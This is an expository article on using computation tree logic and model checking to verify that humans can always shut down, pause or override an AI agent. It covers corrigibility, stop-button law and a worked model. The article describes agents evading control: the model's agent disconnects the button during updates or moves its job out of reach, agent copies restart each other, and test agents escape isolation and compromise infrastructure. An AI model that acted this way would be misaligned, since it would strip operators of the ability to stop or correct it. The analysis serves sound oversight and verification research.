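# Specifying and checking that humans can always still shut down or override an AI system, in branching-time temporal logic

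## The requirement and the logic it is written in

Many plans for keeping AI systems under human control rely on an off switch or some other way for a person to take over. Such a control is of little use if it works only some of the time, so the requirement is that a human can still stop or override the system whatever it has done so far. Temporal logics, which are formal languages for describing how a system may change over time, can express this requirement exactly. In computation tree logic (CTL), it is written AG EF stopped, which means that from every state the system can reach, at least one continuation leads to a state in which it has stopped. A model checker, a program that searches the states of a mathematical model, can then determine whether the formula holds in that model.

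The agent is the AI system that humans must be able to shut down or override. The operator is the human who may stop or override it, and a whole control room counts as one operator. The stop channel is the entire route by which the operator's command changes what the agent does, from the button to the last process the command must reach.

The requirement is only that humans can stop the agent, so an agent that nobody ever stops may satisfy it, as long as stopping it remained possible throughout. Claims that something can still happen, as opposed to claims that it will or will not happen, are called possibility properties. They also arise outside AI. Tripakis (2019), in *Formal Specification*, gives the example "it is possible to recover from any fault". Hillel Wayne, a consultant on formal methods, gives a more familiar example in Computer Things' *Proving What's Possible* (2026), in which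 a man cannot shut down his computer because the system preferences program keeps interrupting the shutdown.

### Why a proof

A developer's log of successful tests does not guarantee that the stop button will work. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) give two reasons for this limit of testing in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. First, testers can miss serious failures. ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation before its release, but users got round its safety precautions within a day. Second, test results carry over only to conditions that resemble the test, so it is hard to rule out that a system recognises a test and behaves differently outside it.

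Testing is less adequate for the stop requirement than for most requirements. Pressing the button ends the run, so each run tests the button at only one moment, and a run without a press gives no direct evidence of what a press would have done. A thousand successful presses cover at most a thousand moments, but "always" covers every situation the agent can get into, including rare ones such as the middle of a software update. A proof can cover all of these situations if the model includes them.

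A proof depends on assumptions, and the list of them may be its most useful part. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) considers an AI system whose goal is to be shut down, so that it presses its own shutdown button as soon as it can break out of an inner sandbox. The paper's informal theorem is that developers would then never create an AI with dangerous capabilities. This depends on four assumptions. The designers must anticipate every dangerous capability when they set up the inner sandbox. Capabilities must not jump too far at once. The system must really pursue its goal and press the button without delay. People must also respond to a shutdown by no longer building stronger systems, which is an assumption about the developers that inspecting the software would not reveal.

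### Transition systems

A statement about every situation needs a mathematical object that contains the situations, usually a transition system. *Principles of Model Checking* (2008), a textbook by Christel Baier and Joost-Pieter Katoen, defines a transition system as a set S of states, a set of action names, a relation → that contains the possible steps between states, a set I of initial states, a set AP of atomic propositions and a labelling function L. Atomic propositions are simple facts such as "the agent has stopped", and L(s) is the set of those that are true in state s. The action names matter when several components communicate, but CTL formulas do not refer to them.

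The textbook's first example is a drinks machine with four states. It starts in *pay*. A coin takes it to *select*, then it moves to *soda* or *beer*, and after delivering the drink it returns to *pay*. The step out of *select* is nondeterministic, meaning that either outcome may occur and the model assigns them no probabilities. Baier and Katoen use nondeterminism, among other things, to represent an unpredictable human user. It suits an unpredictable AI system equally well, because the modeller only has to list what the agent might do next, not why.

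A state is reachable if some finite sequence of steps leads to it from an initial state. Only reachable states count in what follows, because a bad state does no harm if the system can never enter it.

*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) shows one way to describe an agent built on a language model by a handful of states, even though the agent's behaviour depends on the whole transcript of prompts, tool calls and replies. It replaces the transcript with the answers to a short list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent holds write capability, whether it is inside a protected directory and whether an irreversible call has already executed. With k questions there are at most 2^k states, however long the transcript grows. The agent's actions become a finite catalogue of tool-call types, including HALT,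 which hands control to a human and ends the episode safely. The paper also assumes a safe stop state that the system never leaves after entering it.

This reduction works only if the chosen questions capture everything that affects the next step. The paper explicitly assumes that, given the current abstract state and the action, the rest of the transcript makes no difference to the probabilities of what comes next. A plain transition system has no probabilities, but it will still be wrong about the button if the button stops responding under some condition that none of the questions covers.

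### The tree of futures and the CTL operators

Unfolding a transition system from any state gives a tree. That state is the root, its possible next states branch from it, their next states branch from them, and so on. Each path from the root is one way the future could go. *Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications* (Clarke, Emerson and Sistla, 1986) requires every state to have at least one next state, so that every path is infinite. If nothing further happens after a state, the modeller adds a step from that state to itself.

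CTL formulas describe this tree. Each temporal operator has two parts. The first is A, for all paths from the present state, or E, for at least one path. The second concerns a position along the path: X for the next state, F for some state now or later, G for every state from now on, and U for "until". The two parts must always appear as a pair, but one pair may contain another, as in AG EF. The table shows how each operator works in the drinks machine, with state names as atomic propositions and ¬ for "not".

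| Formula | Reading | In the drinks machine |
|---|---|---|
| EX p | p holds after some next step | EX soda is true in *select* |
| AX p | p holds after every next step | AX select is true in *pay* |
| EF p | some path leads to a state where p holds | EF soda is true in *pay* |
| AF p | every path leads to a state where p holds | AF soda is false in *pay*, because the machine may deliver beer every time |
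| AG p | p holds in every state on every path | AG ¬soda is false in *pay* |
| E[p U q] | on some path q comes to hold, and p holds in every state before that | E[¬beer U soda] is true in *pay* |
| A[p U q] | on every path q comes to hold, and p holds in every state before that | A[¬beer U soda] is false in *pay*, because the first drink may be beer |

Several of these operators are abbreviations. Clarke, Emerson and Sistla define EF p as E[true U p] and AF p as A[true U p], and read them as "p potentially holds" and "p is inevitable". AG p is short for ¬EF ¬p, since p holds in every reachable state exactly when no path leads to a state where p fails.

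Clarke and Emerson (1982) introduced CTL in *Design and synthesis of synchronization skeletons using branching time temporal logic*, presented at a 1981 workshop. Emerson and Halpern (1985), in *Decision Procedures and Expressiveness in the Temporal Logic of Branching Time*, describe CTL as an earlier branching-time logic, UB, with an until operator added. Clarke and Emerson also proposed checking CTL formulas automatically against a finite model, and Queille and Sifakis independently proposed essentially the same method in France. In *Model Checking*, their 2007 Turing Award lecture, Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009) recall that the first reaction to the technique was mostly confusion and disinterest, although hardware companies and government agencies later relied on it.

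### What AG EF p means

The same lecture gives AG EF start as the formula for a system that can always be restarted. Replacing "start" with "stopped" gives the shutdown requirement, AG EF stopped. Könighofer, in *Model Checking for CTL*, reads the general form, AG EF p, as "from all reachable states, it is possible to reach a state that satisfies p".

AG EF p is true in an initial state s₀ if and only if, for every state s reachable from s₀, there is a number n ≥ 0 and a sequence of steps s = t₀ → t₁ → … → tₙ such that p is true in tₙ. Since n may be zero, a state where p already holds satisfies the condition. The sequence may be different for each s. The system does not have to follow that sequence, or remain in a state where p holds after reaching one.

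In the course slides *Computational Tree Logic (CTL)*, Farzan (2020) interprets the formula for returning to the start as meaning that, in any state of any possible computation, it is possible to eventually return. EF alone, evaluated in the initial state, would mean only that stopping is possible from the beginning. An agent could meet that requirement and later make itself unstoppable. The AG in front extends the requirement to every later point.

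One can also read the formula AG EF p as an invariant, a condition on single states that holds in every reachable state. Let Can(p) be the set of states from which some sequence of zero or more steps leads to a state where p holds. Then AG EF p holds exactly when every reachable state is in Can(p). The agent may move anywhere within this set but must never leave it. This invariant is unusual because a state's labels do not always show whether the state belongs to Can(p), since membership depends on the steps that can follow. A model checker computes the set by working backwards from the states where p holds.

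Lamport (1998), in *Proving Possibility Properties*, arrives at the same invariant by counting steps. He defines Pₙ as the condition that n steps can make p true and no smaller number can. To show that p is always possible, it is then enough to show that every reachable state satisfies some Pₙ. His example has two counters, x and y, which both start at 0. Each step changes one counter by one, up or down, but y can change only when x is 0. It is always possible for y to become 17, because every combination of values is a finite number of steps away from one where y is 17. From x = 3 and y = 15, for example, three steps bring x back to 0 and two more bring y to 17, so P₅ holds.

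But y may never reach 17. The system could increase x forever, and the distance to 17 would grow with every step, though y could still reach it. AG EF (y = 17) is therefore true in this system, and AF (y = 17) is false. Könighofer gives a smaller example, in which a state can repeat forever even though a path from it to p exists. Logics that evaluate one run at a time cannot express AG EF p, because the run in which x grows forever does not include the other steps the system could have taken.

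By the abbreviations above, the negation of AG EF p is EF AG ¬p, so the formula fails when some path leads to a state from which p can no longer be reached. A reachable set of such states is a trap. For the shutdown requirement, once the system enters a trap, nobody can stop the agent any more.

Not everyone thinks possibility properties are worth proving. Lamport himself opens *Proving Possibility Properties* (1998) by asking what one learns from a proof that a user can press the q key, since a user always can. He answered that one learns about the model. A real machine cannot prevent the key press, so if pressing q is impossible somewhere in the model, the model is wrong. In a later comment on the paper he went further: "One never wants to assert possibility properties as correctness properties". He argued that a system should never give a wrong answer and should eventually give an answer,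 and that knowing it might give the right one is of no interest.

Lamport's objection seems right for a program that computes answers. An off switch is different, because its owner wants the option of using it but usually hopes not to need it. A guarantee that the agent will eventually stop is a different property, and would be unwelcome for an agent meant to run for years. The objection does suggest a serious alternative, though, which is a formula requiring that a halt follow whenever the operator asks for one. Wayne suspects a practical reason why specifications seldom contain possibility properties. Alloy and TLA+, the two languages he mainly works with, do not directly support them, and he admits that he is therefore not used to noticing them.

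### Guaranteed safe AI

A formula like AG EF stopped fits naturally into the research programme that Dalrymple and colleagues call guaranteed safe AI. Three components give a guaranteed safe system a quantitative safety guarantee. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. The safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. The verifier supplies evidence, ideally a proof that others can audit, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. For the stop requirement, the world model would be a transition system covering the agent, the operator and the stop channel, the specification would be AG EF stopped, and the verifier would be a model checker.

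The guarantee holds only relative to the world model, so Dalrymple and colleagues ask that the model include every future effect that bears on the specification. Where feasible, they also want it to be an over-approximation, a simplified model that contains all the real behaviour and possibly some extra. But the approach does not restrict how developers produce the AI system, which may remain a black box as long as the world model and the verifier suffice to establish the result.

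They also rank specifications by how much safety they would provide, from level 0, where there is no specification, to level 7, which would encode everything that humans might want in all contexts. AG EF stopped fits their description of level 3, a hand-written specification for a limited property that is relatively easy to express formally. Its limited scope is part of its appeal, because "the process has halted" is at least a plausible candidate for an atomic proposition, whereas nobody has a satisfactory formal definition of harm. The logics they suggest for specifications include probabilistic computation tree logic, a relative of CTL that can also state how likely an outcome must be.

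Dalrymple and colleagues count AI hardware with a provable remote kill-switch among the "low-hanging fruit", useful tasks that need no complex specification. That is credible for a switch built into a chip, but a whole stop channel is harder because the agent's work need not stay on the chip. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also lists guaranteed safety by design among its research areas, including formally verified world models and systems built from smaller verified components. It adds that such guarantees can be limited to some modules of a system, and the stop channel is an obvious candidate.

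### The running example

The following transition system is invented and far smaller than a model of any real deployment. An agent is working on a long job, and the operator has a stop button. The two take turns. On the operator's turn, the operator may press the button or leave it alone. On the agent's turn, the agent may continue the job, start an update that disconnects the button until the update finishes, or move the job to another machine.

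| State | Whose turn | Possible next states | What the state represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| RUN (initial) | operator | PENDING (press), WORK (no press) | the operator decides whether to press the button |
| WORK | agent | RUN, UPDATE, DETACHED | the agent works on the job |
| UPDATE | agent | UPDATE, RUN | an update is in progress and the button is disconnected |
| PENDING | agent | STOPPED, PENDING | the operator has pressed the button and the agent has not yet halted |
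| STOPPED | nobody | STOPPED | the agent has halted |
| DETACHED | nobody | DETACHED | the job runs on a machine that the button does not reach |

STOPPED and DETACHED lead only to themselves, which satisfies the rule that every state needs a next state. The model starts with one atomic proposition, *stopped*, which is true in STOPPED and false in the other five states. The second column is only for the reader, because CTL does not distinguish steps the operator chooses from steps the agent chooses. A formula such as AG EF stopped depends only on the steps and the labels.

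Unfolding the system from RUN gives a tree whose first level contains PENDING and WORK. The second level has five branches: STOPPED and PENDING after a press, and RUN, UPDATE and DETACHED without one. Because RUN reappears there, the tree is infinite, even though the system has only six states and eleven steps.

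## Deciding which states count as intervention

The modeller decides which states count as intervention by labelling them *stopped*, and what the formula AG EF *stopped* requires depends on that choice. If p implies q in every state, then AG EF p implies AG EF q, so labelling more states *stopped* can make the formula easier to satisfy but never harder. If every state is labelled *stopped*, the formula is true of any system, including one that nobody can stop.

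### From a button to a safe halt

Five obvious candidates for the label differ in how much of the stop channel must have worked. The weakest requires only that a stop button exists. This is true in all six states of the running example, even DETACHED, where the button no longer reaches the job. It is also true when nobody present can use the button. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), an article on the legal side of stopping AI systems, describes an agent that lets a connected oven overheat while the only person there is a child without an account.

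A stricter label is that the operator can press the button now. But pressing it may do nothing. In UPDATE, the operator can push the button down even though it is disconnected. People may also fail to use a button that is available. In February 2026, riders at a station near Boston passed a man caught in an escalator for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped it, and he died ten days later. Perez recounts that a marked stop button was beside them, so the label "someone can press the button now" would have been true the whole time.

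The next candidate is "received", which means that the agent has received a stop command. It is true in PENDING, but the agent may stay there forever. If we delete DETACHED and the step from PENDING to STOPPED from the running example, nothing can halt the agent. Every remaining reachable state still has a path to PENDING, though, so AG EF received is true.

If the specification requires only that the agent's process has exited, the check can count the agent's escape as a successful intervention. Suppose that the agent ends its original process when it moves the job to another machine. Then *exited* is true in DETACHED as well as in STOPPED, and AG EF exited holds throughout the running example.

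An agent may also consist of many processes. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to work in isolation during a test found a way to communicate, and 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Halting one of them would have left the others running. Checking that each process can be halted separately is not enough either. For example, two copies of an agent might each restart the other before the operator can halt both. The operator can halt either copy, so AG EF exited₁ and AG EF exited₂ are both true. But the copies have never both exited at the same time, so AG EF (exited₁ ∧ exited₂) is false, where ∧ means "and". The specification therefore has to put all the conditions for a complete stop inside a single EF.

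The strongest candidate definition counts a state as intervention when the system is at rest in a safe state, with every copy and delegated job halted. Delegated jobs matter because, as Perez points out, a halted system leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent. The definition should also exclude states in which a timer or another program is about to restart the system.

Perez suggests looking for the halt in the conventional software that carries out a language model's output. The output has no effect until that software acts on it, so revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection works whatever the model produces. This helps a modeller, because "no valid credentials remain" is much easier to define than "the agent has given up its plan".

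An agent can be completely at rest even though humans have lost control of it. In one documented case, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. A label that doesn't depend on who gave the command would count this as intervention, and it would also count a crash. If the agent in the model can crash at any moment and come to complete rest, AG EF at_rest is true even without a stop button.

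The remedy is to use two labels. The label *at_rest* means that everything has halted for any reason, and *stopped* means that everything has halted after a valid command from the operator. The requirement is then AG(¬at_rest → EF stopped), where → means "implies". This means that as long as anything is still running, some path leads to a halt that follows the operator's command. From here on, STOPPED means a complete and safe halt. In the running example, the system can enter STOPPED only through PENDING, after a press, and no other state is at rest, so the formula reduces to AG EF stopped.

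### Simple, sequenced, networked and distributed stops

The number of conditions the label needs depends on the system. Perez distinguishes four types of stop. An escalator has a simple stop. Anyone can see the hazard, stopping is usually safe, and one variable, whether the steps are moving, is almost enough for the label. A chemical plant needs a sequenced shutdown. The running process controls heat, pressure and reactive material, so cutting the power abruptly can cause the release the operator wanted to prevent. The plant's label must cover temperatures and pressures as well as whether the equipment is on.

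On a railway, a passenger may raise the alarm, but the driver has to act on it and controllers have to account for the trains behind, so a label that describes only one train is incomplete. Agentic AI similarly needs a stop that works across models, tools, cloud services and downstream systems. The developer, the deployer and the infrastructure operator can each halt part of the system, but none can halt all of it. Unlike a train, the agent may also act to get around the stop.

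This division is a problem for any model with a single operator, because such a model assumes that the parties will act together. Contracts, procedures or law must support that assumption. Otherwise *stopped* may describe a state that no actual person or organisation can bring about.

### Shutdown, pause, override and takeover

An operator often wants to correct an agent without ending its work. For instance, if a customer-service agent is about to refund the wrong person, shutting it down would leave its other customers without help. The table gives a separate requirement for each kind of intervention. The label *running* means the agent is working under its own control, and the formulas assume only a shutdown ends its work permanently.

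| Intervention | What happens | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | the agent and its jobs halt, and stay halted | AG EF stopped |
| Pause | the agent halts and can later continue | AG(¬stopped → EF paused) ∧ AG(paused → EF running) |
| Override | the agent keeps working, but the operator's decision replaces one of its own | AG(¬stopped → EF overridden) |
| Takeover | the operator does the task step by step and can hand it back | AG(¬stopped → EF manual) ∧ AG(manual → EF running) |

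AG EF stopped does not guarantee override, because an agent that ignores every correction but obeys the stop button satisfies it. Continued override means that the operator can intervene, let the agent carry on, and intervene again. The formula in the table covers this because the state after each override is also reachable, so a path must lead from it to another override.

The condition ¬stopped is needed because a permanently shut-down system can't be paused or corrected. Without this condition, AG EF paused would be false in any system that the operator can shut down permanently, since no path leads from the halted state to a paused one.

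If the system must be able to restart after a shutdown, the modeller should add a step from STOPPED back to RUN and require AG(stopped → EF running) alongside AG EF stopped. Without this step, the running example fails the added requirement because STOPPED leads only to itself. The step should represent a decision by the operator, but CTL cannot distinguish that from a restart by the agent.

Work on interface design treats temporary intervention as a requirement in its own right. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) defines an intervention as a temporary change to an automated process, after which the automation takes over again. An emergency stop, by contrast, ends the process. The paper's main example is a car that parks itself. The driver can stop the car to let a group of preschoolers pass. If the car is about to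 roll over the ground around a tree, the driver can steer by hand for a while or make the car change direction earlier than it normally would.

Herrmann extends the idea to individual decisions, such as a maintenance system's advice to replace a pump. A plant operator may reject the advice or raise the pressure threshold that triggers it. He calls a system intervenable if its interface supports the whole range of such actions. The interface must let users observe the process selectively, show them which interventions are possible, and let them quickly start, finish and sometimes revise an intervention.

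His definition fits pause, override and takeover well, but one part of it is a poor fit for an untrustworthy agent. He has the intervention end after a set time or certain events, so that the automation resumes even if users forget to switch it back on. As a formula this is roughly AG(paused → AF running), meaning that every path from a paused state eventually leads back to normal operation. This is sensible for a heating system in party mode, but an operator who has paused an agent on suspicion of sabotage needs the weaker AG(paused → EF running), which requires only that some path leads back, so the pause can last as long as the investigation does.

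### Legal and engineering wording

The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the human-oversight rule for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act, as amended to 27 July 2026. While such a system is in use, the people assigned to oversee it must be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. They must also be able to intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state".

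This requires more than a button or a command, because the halt must be possible and the resulting state must be safe. But Article 14 does not define a safe state or mention copies or delegated jobs. Perez adds that the Act does not specify who may order a halt or on what evidence. Providers also need only enable these abilities "as appropriate and proportionate". AG EF stopped, with the strong label, is therefore stricter than the legal text.

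Article 14 does not yet apply. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, but the EU postponed it in July. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI embedded in regulated products.

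The U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is still a bill. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it on 23 July as H.R. 9917. In late November it was with the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), and Lieu wanted it passed before the current Congress ended. It would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, if the company offering them to others earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.

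The draft dated 13 July would require these companies to maintain four capabilities: to stop inference (running the model to produce outputs); to end user access; to suspend access for particular accounts, users or patterns of use; and to shut the technology down. A modeller would need a different label for each, because stopping inference does not cancel a scheduled job, and ending user access does not halt agents that the developer runs internally. Shutting the technology down is the strongest of the four capabilities but the least clear, because the draft's nine defined terms do not include "shut down".

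Suspending access for some users can be harder than suspending it for everyone. Perez recounts that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. A state where everyone lost access was reachable, but one where only foreign nationals lost it was not.

The bill also covers responses short of a shutdown, but it is unclear whether it would require them. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes the ability to throttle a system as a requirement. In the 13 July draft, the Secretary of Homeland Security only has to consider requiring throttling, as one of several graduated measures. After an emergency order, the draft requires the company to preserve the model weights, the numbers that make up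 the trained model, so a system that has been shut down still exists and could run again. The company must also confirm that it has carried out the order, and the department must then verify this.

Machinery engineers have more exact terms, and the standard IEC 60204-1 defines three stop categories. Category 0 removes power immediately. Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then removes power. Category 2 brings it to a controlled stop but leaves the power on. For an AI agent, category 0 would mean killing every process and revoking every credential at once, and category 1 would let the agent finish or undo a transaction first. Category 2 resembles a pause, in which the agent is idle but its processes and credentials remain ready for use. The comparison is loose, because removing power from one computer does not stop a job running on another. Still, the label "halted" is ambiguous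 unless it specifies what the agent could still do.

ISO 13850, a related standard for emergency stops, requires that a single human action trigger the stop and that the stop override all other functions. The running example violates the second condition because an update takes precedence over the button.

### Preserving the stop channel

An agent that shuts down when its button is pressed today may still remove the button later. Nate Soares and colleagues accounted for this danger in *Corrigibility* (2015), which defines corrigible agents, meaning agents that accept correction. Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) lists their four requirements. The agent must tolerate or assist its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and must not manipulate or deceive them. It should tend to repair safety measures, such as shutdown buttons, if they break. It must also preserve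 the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down as the system evolves.

AG EF stopped captures much of the demand for preservation, because it rules out any step after which stopping is impossible. But it allows the agent to disconnect the button for a while if some path reconnects it. Let *connected* be true in every state of the running example except UPDATE and DETACHED. AG connected forbids even temporary disconnection. The demand for repair is closer to AG(¬connected → AF connected), which requires every path from a disconnected state to restore the connection. An update that can continue forever violates this formula, even though a path back to RUN always exists.

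Thorstad sets aside deception, repair and preservation. His shutdown problem is to design agents that shut down when asked, do not try to prevent such requests, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. He restricts the first two conditions to cases where the agent's actions would lead to existential catastrophe. This suits his purpose of examining arguments that AI poses an existential risk. He notes that different shutdown behaviour may be desirable in different circumstances.

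As a specification for a stop channel, however, the narrower version misses a case. If the button breaks by accident and the agent leaves it broken, the agent has neither tried to prevent a request nor disobeyed one, but nobody can stop it. The restriction to catastrophe also makes modelling harder, because a formula such as AG(catastrophic → EF stopped) needs a label for states in which the agent's actions would lead to catastrophe, which are far harder to define than a halt. Requiring that a stop be possible in every state avoids the need for this label.

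Thorstad also drops a condition from an earlier version by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which says that the agent must not try to get its own shutdown button pressed. Thorstad does not assume that it would be bad for a dangerous agent to encourage its own shutdown. That is a reasonable view of good behaviour, but if the agent presses the button itself, that is no evidence that the operator could have stopped the agent, so the model has to record who pressed the button.

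The AI Kill Switch Act draft deals with preservation mainly after the fact, by requiring companies to report any sabotage of or interference with a lawful shutdown instruction within 15 days of learning of it. Threats can also come from outside the agent. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware designed to reprogram its safety controllers, the devices meant to bring the plant to a safe state.

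### What the model must contain

Much of what decides whether a stop will work lies outside the AI model. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, point out that an agent acquires its tools, sessions and permissions at deployment, and that some of the relevant state may be hidden or out of date when the agent acts. An operator's display can be out of date too. A world model for the stop requirement therefore needs at least these state variables:

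- **Channel:** whether each link works, from the button to the program that carries out the halt.
- **Command:** whether someone has given one, who it was, and whether that person had the authority.
- **Mode:** whether the agent is running, paused, overridden, under manual control or at rest.
- **Copies and delegated work:** which processes, scheduled tasks and restart timers remain active, and whether the channel reaches them.
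- **Access:** which credentials and permissions still work, and who can revoke them.
- **Surroundings:** the conditions that make a halted state safe or unsafe.
- **Display:** what the operator sees, recorded separately from what is true.

The model also needs a step for every agent action that can change one of these variables. These actions include installing an update, copying itself, moving or scheduling a job, creating an account, changing permissions, editing the code that handles the stop command, and changing the record of who the operator is. If the model omits one of them, AG EF stopped may hold in the model only because the modeled agent lacks an ability the real agent has.

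## Choosing the temporal formula

Even after the modeller has defined *stopped*, several formulas could express "humans can always intervene", and a system may satisfy one and violate another. The table compares seven formulas on three versions of the running example: the original, one without DETACHED, and one that keeps DETACHED but makes the agent halt immediately after a press instead of letting it wait in PENDING.

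We need four more labels. The label *can_press* is true wherever a press is a possible next step, which is only in RUN. The label *request* is true in PENDING, where the agent has received the command. The label *running* is true everywhere except STOPPED, and *harm* is true nowhere for now.

| Formula | What it requires | Original | Without DETACHED | No waiting in PENDING |
|---|---|---|---|---|
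| EF stopped | a stop is possible from the start | true | true | true |
| AG EF stopped | a stop remains possible in every reachable state | false | true | false |
| AG EX stopped | a single step can stop the agent in every reachable state | false | false | false |
| AG can_press | the operator can press the button in every reachable state | false | false | false |
| AG AF stopped | the agent stops on every path, whether or not anyone asks | false | false | false |
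| AG(request → AF stopped) | every request leads to a stop | false | false | true |
| AG(running → E[¬harm U stopped]) | while the agent runs, some path stops it with no harm on the way | false | true | false |

AG EX stopped and AG AF stopped each imply AG EF stopped, which implies EF stopped. But neither AG EF stopped nor AG(request → AF stopped) implies the other, as the last two columns show.

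### Possible at the start or possible throughout

EF stopped is true in all three versions because the operator can press the button on the first turn, whatever the agent could do later. People can easily write this formula by mistake if they leave out the "always" when translating "it is always possible to stop the agent" into logic.

Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik (2025) make this mistake in *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems*. They model systems in which a host agent splits a user's request into sub-tasks and passes these to other agents and tools. They define 16 properties for the host agent and 14 for the life of a sub-task. Property HP15, as they word it, makes a reply from the host agent "always possible", but its formula is EF(Resp_H), where Resp_H is the reply to the user. A host agent that answers its first user and then hangs forever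 satisfies this formula. The formula that matches the wording is AG EF(Resp_H). HP16, about drawing up the plan of sub-tasks, has the same mismatch.

The slip matters little there, because HP1 separately requires that every user prompt eventually receive a reply. But none of the 30 properties requires cancellation to stay reachable, although the model lets the user or an external service cancel a sub-task at various points. Property TL11, AG(state = CANCELED → AX(state = CANCELED)), only makes cancellation permanent. It rules out a restart, but a system in which nobody can ever cancel anything satisfies it trivially.

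Some of the other properties rule out cancellation in certain states. Under TL2, a sub-task that is READY and needs outside help must reach DISPATCHING on every path. Under TL4, every sub-task in DISPATCHING must reach IN PROGRESS on every path. Since a cancelled sub-task never leaves CANCELED, cancelling it in either state would violate one of these properties. TL14 requires a sub-task with a permitted retry to return directly to DISPATCHING. In the paper's example, a financial planner invests $1,000 for a user. If the investment fails and the planner schedules a permitted retry, the user cannot cancel until the transaction is under way again.

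The missing requirement could be AG(¬final → EF cancelled), where *final* covers COMPLETED, ERROR and CANCELED. The exception for final states is necessary because TL9 makes ERROR permanent too. But this formula would not help the user with the failed investment, because a path that restarts the transaction before cancelling it satisfies EF. A better repair is to add CANCELED to the acceptable outcomes in TL2, TL4 and TL14. Allegrini and colleagues already do this in TL3, which concerns sub-tasks with a fallback.

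### A stop in one step and a button that always works

Replacing EF with EX would protect that user, because AG EX stopped requires that the system can halt in one step from every state. This suits a switch that cuts the power, if the model represents cutting the power as one step. Otherwise the result depends on how finely the modeller divides time. A stop in the running example takes two steps, a press and a halt, so the formula is false in RUN. If the modeller merged the two steps, EX stopped would become true in RUN even though the real system had not changed. The formula is also too strict for a chemical plant, where no single step leads from full operation to a safe halt.

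AG can_press requires that the operator can press the button in every reachable state. It fails in the running example as soon as the agent reaches WORK, because it is then the agent's turn. Letting the operator act in every state of the model is a better fix than requiring can_press only on the operator's turns. The formula with that restriction is true in all three versions, even the two with DETACHED, because nobody has a turn in DETACHED. Even if the operator can act in every state, AG can_press does not require a press to have any effect.

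Lamport points out that "always enabled" is a safety property and not a possibility property. A run that violates a safety property does so at a specific moment, so a monitor on the live system could raise an alarm as soon as the button stopped working. To detect a violation of AG EF stopped, a monitor would also need information about which steps were still possible later.

### Requiring the halt itself

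AG AF stopped requires the agent to stop on every path. If halts are permanent, the agent must eventually shut down for good. This requirement may suit an agent with a fixed-length job, but it fails in all three versions of the running example because the operator may never press the button.

AG(request → AF stopped) requires a halt only after a request. It has the same form as AG(request → AF grant), which *Temporal Logic + CTL Model Checking* (Könighofer, 2024) uses to show how a model checker evaluates a formula. Unlike AG EF stopped, it is false if the agent may stay in PENDING forever. But it does not rule out DETACHED, because nobody makes a request there. It is even true of a system with no stop button, since that system never receives a request.

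Wayne describes the same pitfall in Computer Things. A model checker may confirm that a worker in the "Retry" state always leaves it eventually, but the result is trivial if the worker can never enter that state. His remedy is to check separately that the state is reachable. For an off switch, one reachable request is not enough, because the agent could disable the button afterwards. A request must stay reachable for as long as the agent has not stopped, which gives a pair of requirements:

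AG(¬stopped → EF request) ∧ AG(request → AF stopped)

The pair implies AG EF stopped, because in any reachable state either the agent has already stopped or some path leads to a request, after which every path leads to a stop. The running example satisfies the pair only if the modeller removes DETACHED and makes the agent halt immediately after a press. The pair still sets no deadline for the halt.

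The "until" formula, AG(running → E[¬harm U stopped]), strengthens AG EF stopped in another way, by counting only paths on which no harm occurs before the system stops. If *harm* is true in no state, the two formulas agree on all three versions. Now suppose that halting the job corrupts a database, so *harm* is true in PENDING. Every path to STOPPED passes through PENDING, so the "until" formula is false even in the version without DETACHED, where AG EF stopped remains true.

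The formula has two weaknesses. First, if *running* covered only the agent's original process, DETACHED would be exempt and the formula would be true in all three versions. Second, E[¬harm U stopped] is false in any running state that is already harmful, because ¬harm must hold from the current state until the stop. The formula therefore fails whenever a running agent can do harm, even if the operator can stop it at once. One solution is to require a harmless path to a stop only from harmless states, and to add AG EF stopped so that a stop remains possible after harm has begun.

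### Why linear-time logic cannot express AG EF p

Many specifications use linear temporal logic (LTL) instead of CTL. An LTL formula describes a single path, using operators such as G and F without A or E. A system satisfies the formula if every path from an initial state does. Some CTL formulas have an exact LTL counterpart. *Comparing LTL, CTL, and CTL\** (Kfoury, 2018) gives the example "whenever p happens, q eventually happens", so AG(request → AF stopped) becomes G(request → F stopped).

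A two-state system is enough to prove that AG EF p has no LTL counterpart. Let p be false in state s and true in state t. From s, the system can stay in s or move to t, and from t it can only stay in t. AG EF p is true in s, because the system can still move to t however long it stays in s.

Deleting the step from s to t leaves s, s, s, … as the only path from s. Since p is never true on that path, AG EF p is false. If some LTL formula φ were equivalent to AG EF p, it would be true in the original system, so every path from s would satisfy it, including s, s, s, …. Then φ would also be true in the reduced system, where that is the only path. But AG EF p is false there, so no LTL formula is equivalent to it. Course notes from Saarland University give a proof of this kind.

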